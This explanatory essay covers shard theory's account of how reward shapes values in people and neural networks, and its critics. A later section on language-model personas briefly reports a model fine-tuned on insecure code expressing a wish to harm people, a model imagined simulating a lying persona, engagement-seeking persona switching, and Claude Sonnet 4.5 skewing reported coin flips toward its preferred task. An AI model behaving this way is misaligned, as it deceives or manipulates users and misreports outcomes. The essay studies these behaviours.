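# Shards in shard theory: what they are and how they might be defined precisely

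## What shard theory is and what it calls a shard

Shard theory is a hypothesis about what happens inside a learner, whether a person or an artificial neural network, when reward shapes its behavior. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed it in 2022. They propose that such a learner acquires many separate influences on its decisions rather than one fixed goal. These influences grow out of past rewards, and each is active in some situations and inactive in others. Pope and Turner call them shards, a name Turner adapted from a phrase of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

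The theory appeared as a series of essays on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety. Pope and Turner began the series, *Shard Theory* (2022), in July with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The central essay, *The shard theory of human values*, followed on 4 September, according to LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page. The theory is mainly about human values, but its authors meant it to cover artificial agents too, and much of its vocabulary comes from machine learning.

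### Policies, rewards and credit

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial, error and reward, the network often serves as a policy: it takes in an observation and returns a probability for each action open to the agent. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching page, describes the usual design for a choice among separate actions. The last layer of the network gives every action a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

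p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the logit of action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose an infant could reach, crawl or cry, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If some part of the network adds 1 to the logit for crawling, reaching and crawling tie at about 47 percent each and crying falls to about 6 percent. So a computation can influence a decision without settling it, by raising or lowering an action's logit.

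Reward, in an artificial agent, is a number that the training program supplies after the agent acts. In an animal it is a signal from certain brain circuits, for instance when sugar touches the tongue. An occasion on which reward changes the learner's circuits is a reinforcement event. One of the simplest training methods, known as REINFORCE, makes the change as follows:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log p(action taken)

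The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. In the infant example, if we treat the three logits as the weights and set both the learning rate and the reward to 1, one rewarded reach raises the probability of reaching from 67 to about 77 percent. With a reward of zero, nothing changes.

Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier on the update. The policy may contain no representation of reward, a fact Pope and Turner rely on heavily. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope denied that reward is itself what the trained system values, and called it "the chisel that shapes those values". In lecture slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two roles that theorists have wanted reward to play in a natural agent, which are to provide signals for learning and to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Shard theory treats reward as a learning signal,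 so whether a particular agent also comes to seek reward depends on what it happened to learn.

Credit assignment determines which of the many computations running before a reward are strengthened by it. In an artificial network, the gradient assigns credit. It changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so an inactive unit's outgoing weights stay the same. Training therefore strengthens the connection between what the network was representing and what it did, which is one reason to expect learned behavior to depend on context.

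How the brain assigns credit is much less certain. David Udell, who worked with Pope and Turner's group, guesses in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) that the reward circuits might strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds but not just before then. This rule is crude, since it would reinforce a baby's random twitches along with the movement that brought a lollipop to his mouth. But the twitches do not reliably precede sugar, so later rewards would keep strengthening his reaching for bright red disks and not the twitches.

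A world model is the part of an agent that represents and predicts the agent's surroundings. A person uses theirs to know that there is milk in a closed refrigerator.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's account of human values rests on three assumptions. One is that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and planning, learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes set its general layout and learning rules, but the detailed connections start out close to random. Udell adds that the brainstem gives a newborn some ready-made reflexes, so a baby is not wholly blank under this assumption. The assumption limits what genes can reward directly. A newborn has no circuit for "juice" that genes could attach a reward to, so the inborn reward circuits have to rely on simple sensory signs such as sweetness.

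Shard theory also assumes that the brain trains itself by prediction, which machine learning researchers call self-supervised learning. In Udell's example, the brain guesses what lies at the edge of vision before the eyes turn to look, and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. Rewards come too rarely to teach a learner much about a complicated world, but the brain can test its predictions constantly, so on this view it learns most of its world model through prediction.

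The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning, in which inborn circuits release reward and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it.

An artificial agent that starts from random weights and learns from reward has a blank start and reinforcement learning by design. For people, both are empirical claims, and critics have disputed the blank start in particular. Language models are a mixed case because they usually train on text prediction for a long time first, so reinforcement learning acts on a network that already contains many learned computations.

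### The juice example

Pope and Turner explain the growth of a shard through a baby who learns to like juice. At first she waves her arms about with little purpose. By chance a pouch of juice reaches her mouth, and the taste of sugar activates her inborn reward circuit. Credit assignment strengthens whatever had just been active, including the sight of the pouch and the movement toward it. After some repetitions she has a reflex, "if juice is in view, reach." She doesn't have a goal in any rich sense, since nothing triggers the reflex when the pouch is behind her back.

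Meanwhile, prediction improves her world model until it can keep track of a pouch that she saw a moment ago but can no longer see. Sometimes she turns around, sees the pouch, reaches for it by the old reflex, and gets sugar. Credit assignment then strengthens a second rule, to turn around when there is juice behind her. An entry in her world model triggers this rule, since she can't see the pouch. Udell describes the same kind of chaining with the lollipop. If crying happens to bring a red disk close enough to trigger the reaching rule, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the eating.

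Later the child learns to plan, which means predicting where possible actions lead. The computations that sugar has reinforced now affect her choice of plan too. They make her more likely to choose a plan that ends with juice, and they may make her less likely to choose one that ends without any. Pope and Turner call each such influence a bid. Other computations, with their own histories of reward, bid at the same time, and what the child does depends on all of them together. The juice-shard is the whole collection of juice-related influences, from the early reflex to the bids on plans, though Pope and Turner think it need not be a full subagent.

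The example is illustrative, and nobody has traced these steps through the neural circuits of an actual infant. It is appealing because it links a reflex to something closer to a desire through a continuous series of steps. *shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), a review that compares the theory with findings in psychology and neuroscience, retells it as a progression from grabbing at the pouch, to moving about to find it, to modelling where it might be. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a similar process in adults, with a less obvious reward. A friend's smile triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this creates a lasting influence in favor of friendship.

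### The definition and its three parts

The September essay defines a shard of value as the contextually activated computations that are "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". In the example, these events are the many occasions on which juice set off the sugar reward. A subshard is a contextually activated component of a shard, such as the rule "if juice is in view, reach". Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence on decision-making, so the term covers reaching for a juice pouch as well as values in the everyday sense, such as honesty.

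"Context" also has a special meaning here, namely the inputs that reach a computation inside the brain or network, which can differ from the outside situation. A pouch in a closed cupboard is part of the baby's situation, but if she has no idea that it is there, it is not part of the context for her juice-shard. A vivid memory of juice can be part of that context even if she is in an empty room. Pope told AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, that a person's own thoughts count as well. A shard might become active when someone notices that their thinking has turned unkind, and push the next thought in a kinder direction, with no outward sign of either. Udell points out that a shard cannot respond to a concept that the network does not represent anywhere.

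Other definitions from people close to the theory differ in emphasis. Udell calls shards contextually activated computations that steer behavior, and describes reinforcement separately. The definition that Udell and Noosphere89 wrote for the Alignment Forum's wiki is nearly the same, and explicitly applies to both biological and artificial networks. Pope spoke of "contextually-activated decision influences" on AXRP. Together, these versions contain three conditions: context activates a shard, the shard influences decisions, and it comes from a set of similar reinforcement events. Much of the later disagreement about shards is over which of these conditions is essential.

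A shard differs from a fixed preference because context activates it. Pope explained the difference using Filan's example of a person on a diet who does not want an Oreo nearby. If that person assigned one constant value to cookies and another to fitness, hiding the package would be pointless, since seeing it would change neither value. Hiding it makes sense if the sight of an Oreo activates an influence that is otherwise inactive. But this condition is weak on its own, because nearly every unit in a network responds to some inputs and not to others, and the definition includes no threshold for how selective a computation has to be.

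The requirement that a shard influence decisions is meant to narrow this down, but it is also loose. The circuits that recognize a juice pouch influence what the baby does, because she would not reach for the pouch without them, but she also uses them when she pushes it away. To exclude ordinary perception, "influence" has to mean a push toward or away from something. The example of the bids suggests this reading, but the short definition does not state it.

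The origin condition is the most demanding. It excludes a newborn's brainstem reflexes, however strongly they affect behavior. It also makes being a shard depend partly on history. If one network learned its weights from reward and an engineer set another's to the same values by hand, the two would behave identically, but on a strict reading only the first would have shards. It is also unclear what counts as "reinforcement". Pope said on AXRP that GPT models can act on almost any set of values depending on the prompt, and they acquire much of that range from predicting text, without any reward for the actions. This is less of a problem for Udell, who treats supervised learning as the special case of reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs do not affect what it sees next. On his usage, a correction to a prediction can serve as a reinforcement event.

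Pope and Turner defined shards only in words. They gave no procedure for listing the shards in a trained network or a brain, and other researchers soon asked for a more formal definition. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) tries to make the idea concrete by treating shards as loosely coupled, relatively independent subnetworks. Each one produces some behavior that earned reward in the past, and becomes active to the degree that the present state resembles the states that led to that reward. This is closer to something researchers could look for, but it doesn't specify how loose the coupling must be or how to measure the resemblance. The essay also expresses puzzlement about what it would mean for such subnetworks to compete or form coalitions.

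Filan asked Pope whether a single shard can both prompt a person to think of an option and influence how the person judges it, or whether different shards are responsible for each. Pope replied that one could describe it either way, and that there was no evidence for preferring one description to the other.

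## The view that a shard is a bundle of reinforced influences, not an agent

In an appendix to their September essay, Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. They write that shards are not "discrete subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces". They therefore reject the idea that the juice-shard is a small agent inside the child that wants juice and works out how to get it.

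A thermostat meets that low standard. It keeps a room near one temperature by turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it has no model of the room and never compares plans. A bacterium such as *E. coli* keeps swimming while the food around it gets more concentrated and turns at random when it doesn't, so it drifts toward food without a map. The baby's reaching reflex likewise reliably leads to juice without representing juice as a goal.

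A subagent would need its own world model and somewhere to hold and compare plans. Pope and Turner think the child has one world model, which all her shards use. Her juice-shard and a shard for pleasing adults would use the same knowledge of where the kitchen is. Their account of credit assignment gives no reason why the brain would build a second world model just for juice. The view also avoids a regress, because explaining the child's desire for juice by a smaller agent that desires juice would leave the desire unexplained, whereas a reflex is simple enough to serve as a starting point.

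One commenter on the essay doubted that shards share a world model. The neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy have proposed that people choose between an apple and a chocolate bar, for example, by retrieving memories of each, and that separate memory networks take turns feeding into the decision. If so, the commenter argued, the memory that juice tasted sweet is its own small world model, which leaves out unrelated knowledge such as when adults expect a thank-you. This may be right, and it would make having a separate world model a matter of degree. But a store of memories does not make plans, so it would still be far from a subagent.

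### How shards vary

Pope and Turner describe two scales on which shards differ. One is sophistication, which runs from if-then reflexes to shards that can plan by using the world model to steer toward a particular future. The other is the range of contexts that activate the shard. One shard might be active only when a person is hungry and a lollipop is in the middle of their visual field, and another whenever they think about a certain friend.

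A shard can be high on one scale and low on the other. Someone may check their phone by reflex in almost any idle moment, which is a crude influence with a broad context. Someone else may plan carefully, but only before a chess tournament.

Both scales affect how closely a shard resembles an agent. We usually expect an agent to pursue its goal whenever it can, but a shard that is inactive for most of the day does not. A shard that plans and is active in almost every situation is much harder to distinguish from a subagent. Pope and Turner's comparison with bacteria covers only "most" shards, so it allows for such cases. Turner guesses that even the most advanced shards have no private world model, but he has also called himself relatively ignorant about how advanced shards behave.

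### The family-shard

The appendix describes a shard as just a collection of subshards. A person's family-shard might contain one subshard that steers toward futures where the family is happy, and another that influences decisions so that the person's mother is proud. These subshards often push toward the same decision, but they could conflict over a job abroad that would make the mother proud and leave the rest of the family missing the person who took it.

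For Turner, "family shard" is an abstraction, a convenient name for a mixed set of subshards that trace back to similar reinforcement events, such as time spent with the family. He thinks the subshards of one shard mostly do not all steer toward the same kind of future. This is a good reason not to call the shard an agent, since its parts need not serve a single goal. It also limits what the label can explain, because "her family shard made her turn down the job" is not very informative until we know which subshard was active.

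A shard is therefore broader than a single heuristic, which is only one subshard. The policy is broader than any one shard, since it depends on all the shards together with perception and planning. For example, a child can lose her taste for juice while most of her policy stays the same.

These distinctions are clearest in a learner with a varied history of rewards. If a game-playing network earned reward only for winning, nearly everything it learned might trace back to similar events, and one shard could then include almost the whole policy.

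### Shards as cached behavior

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, gives the bundle view a more technical basis. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A direct optimizer works out the best response afresh in each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves and countermoves. An amortized optimizer does the expensive work beforehand. It learns a mapping from situations to good responses, and afterwards only has to apply the mapping. With s for a situation and a for an action, the difference is roughly this:

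direct: for each new s, find the a that maximizes score(s, a)

amortized: find the weights w that minimize Σ_i loss(f_w(s_i), a_i), then for each new s use f_w(s)

Here f_w is the learned mapping, and a_i is a good response to the past situation s_i. A reinforcement learner has no list of good responses to copy, so methods such as REINFORCE make rewarded actions more probable instead. In chess, a program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, while a purely amortized player would have to learn from millions of games but could then move almost at once.

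Millidge thinks shard theory mainly describes amortized agents. On this reading, shards are cached responses that led to reward in the past and that the network now repeats and generalizes. This fits Pope and Turner's point that the agent need not seek reward, since the learned mapping from situations to responses works without it.

The fit is imperfect because Pope and Turner's more sophisticated shards bid on plans, and planning is a form of direct optimization. As Millidge notes, people appear to act on autopilot when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and to plan when a task is new and they have the energy. A comment on *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, the forum version of Millidge's essay on shards as subnetworks, suggests how shards could cover both cases. A reflexive shard would bid directly for an output, such as licking a lollipop in view. Other shards would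 bid for control of a search process, which would then look for the output the competing shards score highest.

Millidge asks why behavior, even if it is cached, should split into shards at all. A network might first work out what situation it is in, choose one abstract action, and then translate that action into movements. Any competition inside it would be between interpretations of the situation, not between separate pushes toward different actions. Or the whole network might be a single circuit, in which every reward slightly changes the probability of every action.

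Credit assignment partly explains how behavior splits. If juice and company activate different units, the rewards from each will strengthen different connections. But many units will be active in both contexts, so how far behavior splits is an empirical question.

Millidge found the evidence mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and units in later layers tend to depend on many earlier ones. Transformers, the networks behind language models, seemed to have more separable circuits, including one that continues repeated patterns. Neither was a large network trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions, and Millidge knew of almost no studies of such networks.

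*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes relatively few parameters in a language model already trained on text. It proposes breaking these changes down into a small set of components, which researchers could call "shards". The finding makes separable parts more plausible, but the few changed weights could still belong to a single computation that can't be divided this way.

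The bundle view could hold even if shards overlap a good deal, because influences grouped by a common history can still share circuits with influences in other shards. Pope has even described shards as dense regions in a continuous distribution of computations. The view would face a more serious problem if the whole system were one big circuit, since there would be no distinct influences to group.

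### Inferring a shard from an urge

Suppose someone passing a box of donuts feels an urge to take one. Pope and Turner list several possible sources. A donut-shard may be active because the person can see and smell the donuts and knows an easy way to get one. A pleasure-shard may produce the urge because the person's world model predicts that eating the donut will be enjoyable. Or a social shard, strengthened by past approval for fitting in, may produce it because the person's friends are all eating donuts. The urge could feel much the same in all these cases, so it does not show that the person has a donut-shard.

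The three sources lead to different behavior when the context changes. If the urge is social, it should fade when the friends leave. If it comes from a pleasure-shard, ice cream might satisfy it just as well. Animal psychologists use a related method when they make a reward worthless and see whether the animal still works for it. But several shards can be active at once, so one such change may not identify the source of the urge.

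A person with a donut-shard may also want to lose it. Pope and Turner observe that many people with a fear of spiders would like to be rid of it, and they regard this as normal for a learner made of many influences. Some of a person's shards can bid for a future in which another shard is weaker. Wanting to change one's own motivations would be harder to explain if a person were a single agent with a single goal.

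### The sunflower test

Although one urge can come from many sources, Pope and Turner argue that shard theory can't explain just any behavior by inventing a shard for it. They use the made-up claim that people reliably become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, and so become easier to sell things to or ask favors from. Shard theory could explain this only if people had been rewarded for timidity near sunflowers. People probably have pleasant memories of looking at sunflowers or going to the field where they grow, which could strengthen an urge to go and see sunflowers but would not make anyone timid. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the effect, and Pope and Turner point out that the effect doesn't exist.

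Turner and Pope contrast this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many volunteers followed an experimenter's orders to give another person what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. Parents and teachers reward children for obeying, so an authority figure and an official-looking procedure should strongly activate shards for obedience. Turner adds that, under the theory, it would be surprising if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. He and Pope do not claim they could have predicted the rate of obedience.

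Shard theory explains a pattern in altruism in the same way. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same amount of money to save a child far away. People's rewarding experiences of helping children mostly happen face to face, so seeing a child in danger should activate the relevant shard more strongly than knowing about one.

The sunflower case is a fairly weak test. Pope and Turner chose a claim they already knew was false, and most other theories of motivation would rule it out too. Shard theory also doesn't rule out odd responses in individuals. In 1920 the psychologists John Watson and Rosalie Rayner made a loud noise behind an infant, known as Little Albert, each time he touched a white rat. He came to fear the rat, and then a rabbit, a dog and a sealskin coat. A person could presumably learn to be timid near sunflowers too.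 The theory does rule out most people sharing such a response without having similar histories.

Individual histories are also hard to check, because an experimenter rarely knows which rewards a person has received over a lifetime and may be tempted to fill the gaps with whatever history would fit. Some of Pope and Turner's own explanations are incomplete in this way. People often prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, yet prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards, but admit that they can't satisfactorily explain why. They also mention a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, and say they may have misapplied the theory.

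The hardest cases for the theory are behaviors with no history of reward. A comment thread on the essay, *I wonder how the following behavioral patterns fit into Shard Theory*, describes rats that had always found very salty water unpleasant and had learned to fear a cue for it. When the rats were deprived of salt, the same cue attracted them. The thread also mentions mothers that groom and care for their first young immediately after birth. A reply concedes that theories with hardwired mechanisms predict both behaviors better than a shard theory limited to reinforcement and self-supervised learning. The theory therefore does constrain predictions, but its simplest version gets these two cases wrong.

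### The objection that shards are just heuristics

Other critics think the bundle view is reasonable but adds little. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that, taken literally, it mostly restates a default assumption in machine learning. Many researchers, especially skeptics of deep learning, already assume that a neural network is a set of heuristics. Ngo would rather treat shards as a spectrum from heuristics to agents.

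That assumption comes in stronger and weaker forms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a strong one, the deflationary view that language models only match statistical patterns and have no grasp of the facts and principles behind them. On this view, the models are close to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent by looking up its answers in an enormous table.

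Turner replied to Ngo that he had always taken "assume heuristics" to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions. He said shard theory is about "interchaining and interlocking heuristics from which intelligence is gradually constructed". These heuristics build on one another, unlike the entries in a lookup table. In the juice example, turning around helps the baby only because the older rule for reaching then takes over.

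A March 2026 discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* gives Turner's distinction some support. Several commenters accepted that language models rely heavily on shallow circuits but doubted that much follows from this about what the models can do. One compared the circuits to logic gates, which are trivial individually but can be combined into almost any program. This is a good reply to the deflationary view, but it applies to any network that can chain its parts together, so it does not show that shard theory in particular is informative.

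Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt by comparing Pope and Turner's account with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned both to propose moves and to estimate how good a position is. Roger suggested that replacing the part that estimates value with a group of shards would produce something very close to shard theory. But that part is a neural network, and neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts anyway. Roger asked whether shards are just a way to describe networks in terms people can understand, or whether the theory claims that some networks have shards and others do not.

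The bundle view adds a claim about history, that an influence should be most active in contexts like those where reward strengthened it. The claim that networks are heuristics is not enough to predict which heuristics to expect, or when. Researchers can check the claim about history in an artificial agent because they can record every reward it receives. Millidge remarked that much of shard theory seems to reinvent behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains behavior by past conditioning. Turner rejects the comparison because strict behaviorists avoided appeals to mental states, whereas a shard's context can include thoughts and predictions. A reply to Turner pointed out that some behaviorists consider an animal's mental state too.

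Turner's claim that heuristics interlock to build intelligence is harder to test, because he has not said how closely they must interlock or what a network would look like if they didn't.

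## The view that shards range from reflexes to goal-directed subagents

Richard Ngo, who criticizes shard theory, thinks the useful idea is a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into larger units, which combine again, and the units become more goal-directed toward the top. A shard at the bottom would be a reflex like the baby's reaching, and one near the top would be a subagent. Ngo points out that the idea is old. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described intelligence this way in *The Society of Mind*. In one of Minsky's examples, he is bored and sleepy but keeps working on a problem by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it. He attributes this to an "agency" for work that used anger to hold off sleep.

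Ngo objects to the word "just" in Pope and Turner's phrase "just collections of subshards", because a collection of heuristics might amount to a planner with a goal. He argues that Pope and Turner, by stressing how little most shards resemble agents, pass over the most interesting question, which is how agents emerge from such collections.

Another critic described this as a hole in the middle of the theory, which includes little about how rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards with beliefs and desires of their own. The critic worried that shard theory had moved the old puzzle of how a bag of heuristics becomes a rational agent inside the head. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap and said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material.

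### How a reflex could grow into an agent

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo makes his own suggestion for filling the gap. He describes shards as "subagents that encode separate motivations". Systematization happens when an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and conclude that honesty matters only when it makes people better off. They might then lie whenever lying is useful. In shard terms, one concern now affects almost every decision, and an older one has lost most of its influence.

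Ngo thinks how far this goes depends on the balance between simplicity, which favors the single broad value, and conservatism, which favors keeping the old ones. One commenter asked why an agent that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that summarizes them. The agent could keep using the summary as a shortcut. Ngo replied that the old values are often poorly defined, especially where they conflict, and that systematizing them supplies an answer. This explains why someone might want a rule for hard cases, but it is less clear why the rule should also override honesty in easy ones. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative. He also notes that people seldom systematize their taste in food, so even if he is right, many shards may never move far up the hierarchy.

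David Udell emphasizes size more. In the overview *Shard Theory*, Udell describes the simplest shard as a circuit that recognizes something and triggers a fixed sequence of behavior, and warns against modeling it as a planner. But a person's shards together make up most of the neocortex, so large ones can be quite intelligent. Udell's example is a student who turns down the best law school offer for fear that the school would strengthen an egoistic streak. The student's other shards steer away from the school while they still have the power to do so. Udell gives the same explanation for why people avoid heroin even though they know it would be intensely rewarding.

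These are good examples of people protecting their values, but they don't show that any individual shard plans. Suppose the student has one planner, which predicts that law school will lead to a more selfish life. A shard for friendship only has to push against going to law school when that prediction comes up. The planner would supply the foresight, so the shard could be fairly simple.

Kaj Sotala, who has written a long series of essays on models of the mind as made of parts, starts from subagents and reaches a similar range. Accounts of shard theory often contrast it with subagent models because shards can be irrational and inactive most of the time. Sotala replied that the same is probably true of most of a person's subagents in his model. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), he treats the habit of checking a phone as a subagent that only responds to boredom with an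 intention to look at the phone. The occasional interesting post sustains the habit.

Other parts in Sotala's model, which he calls protectors, exist to keep a bad experience from happening again. He imagines a man named Eric who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so one protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each response is crude, but together they form a rough strategy that nobody planned.

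Parts can also become less like agents. Sotala cites the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and colleagues, who report that behavior is largely goal-directed at first and gradually becomes habitual with repeated training. A shard that at first involves careful planning could therefore become a reflex.

### What would make a shard a subagent

These authors don't all mean the same thing by "agent". *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. That list is for whole systems. For a part of a system, the authors disagree mostly about five properties, which we can illustrate with the juice-shard.

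The shard would have its own goal if its subshards all pushed toward futures with juice. It would have its own search if it generated and compared plans itself instead of relying on a planner shared by all shards. Its means would be flexible if it found another way to get juice when the usual one was blocked. It would have its own beliefs if it used information about the world that the child's other shards did not. It would protect its future influence if it opposed moving to a house without juice because the shard would weaken there.

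| Property | Pope and Turner | Ngo | Udell | Sotala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own goal | For some subshards, but rarely for a whole shard | Yes, high in the hierarchy | Yes, for large shards | Yes, for many parts |
| Its own search | Shards mostly influence a shared planner | Implied, high in the hierarchy | Implied for large shards | Yes for a planning part, no for habits |
| Flexible means | Yes, for advanced shards | Implied, high in the hierarchy | Yes, for large shards | Yes for goal-directed parts, no for habits |
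| Its own beliefs | Probably not | No clear position | Possible, depending on the wiring | Yes, at least in part |
| Protects its influence | Some shards push to weaken others | No clear position | Yes, for large shards | Protectors suppress other parts |

Protecting influence matters because a shard that is never active is never reinforced. If a health-shard steers someone away from the candy store, the candy-shard can't act there and misses the reward that would have strengthened it. In a toy model, each shard has a logit, and the softmax function turns the two logits into the probability of following each shard. With equal logits, each shard prevails half the time. If repeated reinforcement raises the health-shard's logit by 3 and the candy-shard's stays the same, the health-shard prevails about 95 percent of the time. Such one-sided reinforcement could make an agent more single-minded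 over the years, but only if a shard can affect which situations the agent enters, which a reflex can do only by accident.

### Whether shards have their own beliefs

Turner's guess that even advanced shards lack private world models is partly a warning against imagining shards as little people in the head. The commenter who cited Shadlen and Shohamy's work on memory gave two further reasons to doubt this guess. One comes from therapies such as Internal Family Systems, in which people address parts of themselves almost as if they were separate individuals. These parts often seem to have their own picture of the world. For example, a part formed in childhood might treat disagreement as dangerous long after the person knows that it isn't.

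The other reason is that mood affects memory. People who are upset find it easier to remember bad things about their lives, and being upset also tends to activate particular shards. A shard active mainly when someone is upset would therefore work with a gloomier set of facts than one active when the person is happy.

The therapeutic evidence is weak because the therapist asks the person to speak for a part, and the exercise itself may produce the part's apparent beliefs. The finding about mood is stronger, but it shows only a difference in access. Someone who is upset may not think of a happy holiday until a friend mentions it, and then remember it well. That would be consistent with different shards searching a single store of memories in different ways.

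Differences in access might still matter a good deal. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo (2014) discusses akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. He argues that if people have at least some different beliefs and desires in different situations, they can rationally do what seems best for "part of me" while acting against what seems best for "me". This argument requires only that different beliefs guide a person at different moments, not that the person has separate stores of memory.

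Udell makes the question more concrete by asking about feature detectors, the parts of a network that respond to particular things such as a red disk. If all the shards use the same detectors, one world model feeds into all of them. If a shard has detectors that no other shard uses, it has its own way of dividing up the world, which guides behavior only after that shard becomes active. Most networks could fall in between, with shared detectors for common objects and private ones for things relevant to only one shard.

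### Personas as a larger kind of unit

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a unit in language models that context selects and that is much closer to a full agent than most shards. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, point out that a language model learning to predict text has to represent what the characters in a story believe and want. They call these simulated characters personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

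They roughly define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. A persona can meet this definition, but it is broader than a shard because it combines beliefs, personality and many desires in one character. For example, a persona that liked juice would also have some attitude to honesty. Several shards normally influence a decision together, whereas one persona usually accounts for a whole reply. Personas come mainly from predicting text, while shards come from reinforcement events.

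The two ideas lead to different expectations about training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. If the training had strengthened only influences that are active during programming, most of the change should have been limited to programming. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who sabotages code without being asked might be malicious, and a malicious character would be malicious elsewhere too. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the training no longer had this broad effect. A defender of shards could reply that the network's internal context included a representation of malice, and that training strengthened influences tied to it. That is possible, but the persona model more directly predicts the spread to unrelated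 conversations.

Personas also illustrate private beliefs clearly. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate a lying Alice. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, who would truthfully deny knowing about them. The network would contain the information in both cases, but it would not be among Bob's beliefs.

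Switching between personas could serve a goal that none of them has. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different personas until one held the user's attention, even if no persona had engagement as a goal. So goal-directed behavior in the whole system does not show that any one part has the goal.

A persona can also influence text outside its own part of the conversation. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a user's message announcing a coin flip, with heads assigned to a task the model prefers and tails to one it tends to avoid. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the model from before the Assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in its voice or the underlying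 network acquired preferences of its own.

### How much of the disagreement is about words

Some of the disagreement is clearly about the word "subagent". When a critic told Sotala that "habitual subagent" was an odd phrase, because "agent" implies a goal, he said he had drifted toward "subsystems" and "parts" for that reason. In his entry on subagents for the Alignment Forum's wiki, Sotala allows that they may be passive, just "different sets of beliefs" that one system uses one at a time. Turner could accept many subagents of that kind.

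Pope has shown that a three-layer network trained with REINFORCE can be described as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training is identical either way. He thinks the second description becomes informative when the layers specialize, so that rewards for different tasks change different layers. In the same discussion, he described the computations that make up shards as "agentic" and "values-implementing", which sounds closer to Ngo's view than to the September essay.

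The choice of words can still have practical effects. One of Sotala's readers argued that inner conflict can be explained without agency, by assuming only that several programs can be active at once. In this reader's experience, people who believe in inner agents start treating parts of themselves as enemies. There is also a theoretical problem. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that there is no good mathematical formalism for agents made of agents. Kulveit wants one in which the parts and the whole are the same type of object, which rules out a model where agents vote and the result is a contract.

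The choice of words depends partly on factual questions, some of which are hard to settle by watching behavior. If a child finds a new way to get juice, or resists moving to a house without any, the juice-shard may itself be flexible and protective, or a planner shared with other shards may produce the behavior. Whether shards have separate beliefs is easier to test in an artificial agent. Researchers could train an agent to fetch juice in some episodes and visit an adult in others, with both routes passing through the same door. They could then move the door and let the agent learn its new position only while fetching juice. If the agent went straight to the new door on its next visit to the adult, the two shards would share at least that part of the world model. If it kept going to the old one, even with the same cues to the door's position available, that would be evidence of separate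 beliefs.

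## The view that a utility function describes a learned agent better

Someone can accept that reward builds up a learner's motivations piece by piece and still doubt that the result is best described in terms of those pieces. Economists usually describe a chooser by a utility function, a fixed rule that scores outcomes by how much the chooser prefers them. On this view, the child who likes juice has one set of preferences in which juice ranks high, and we can predict what she does without mentioning shards.

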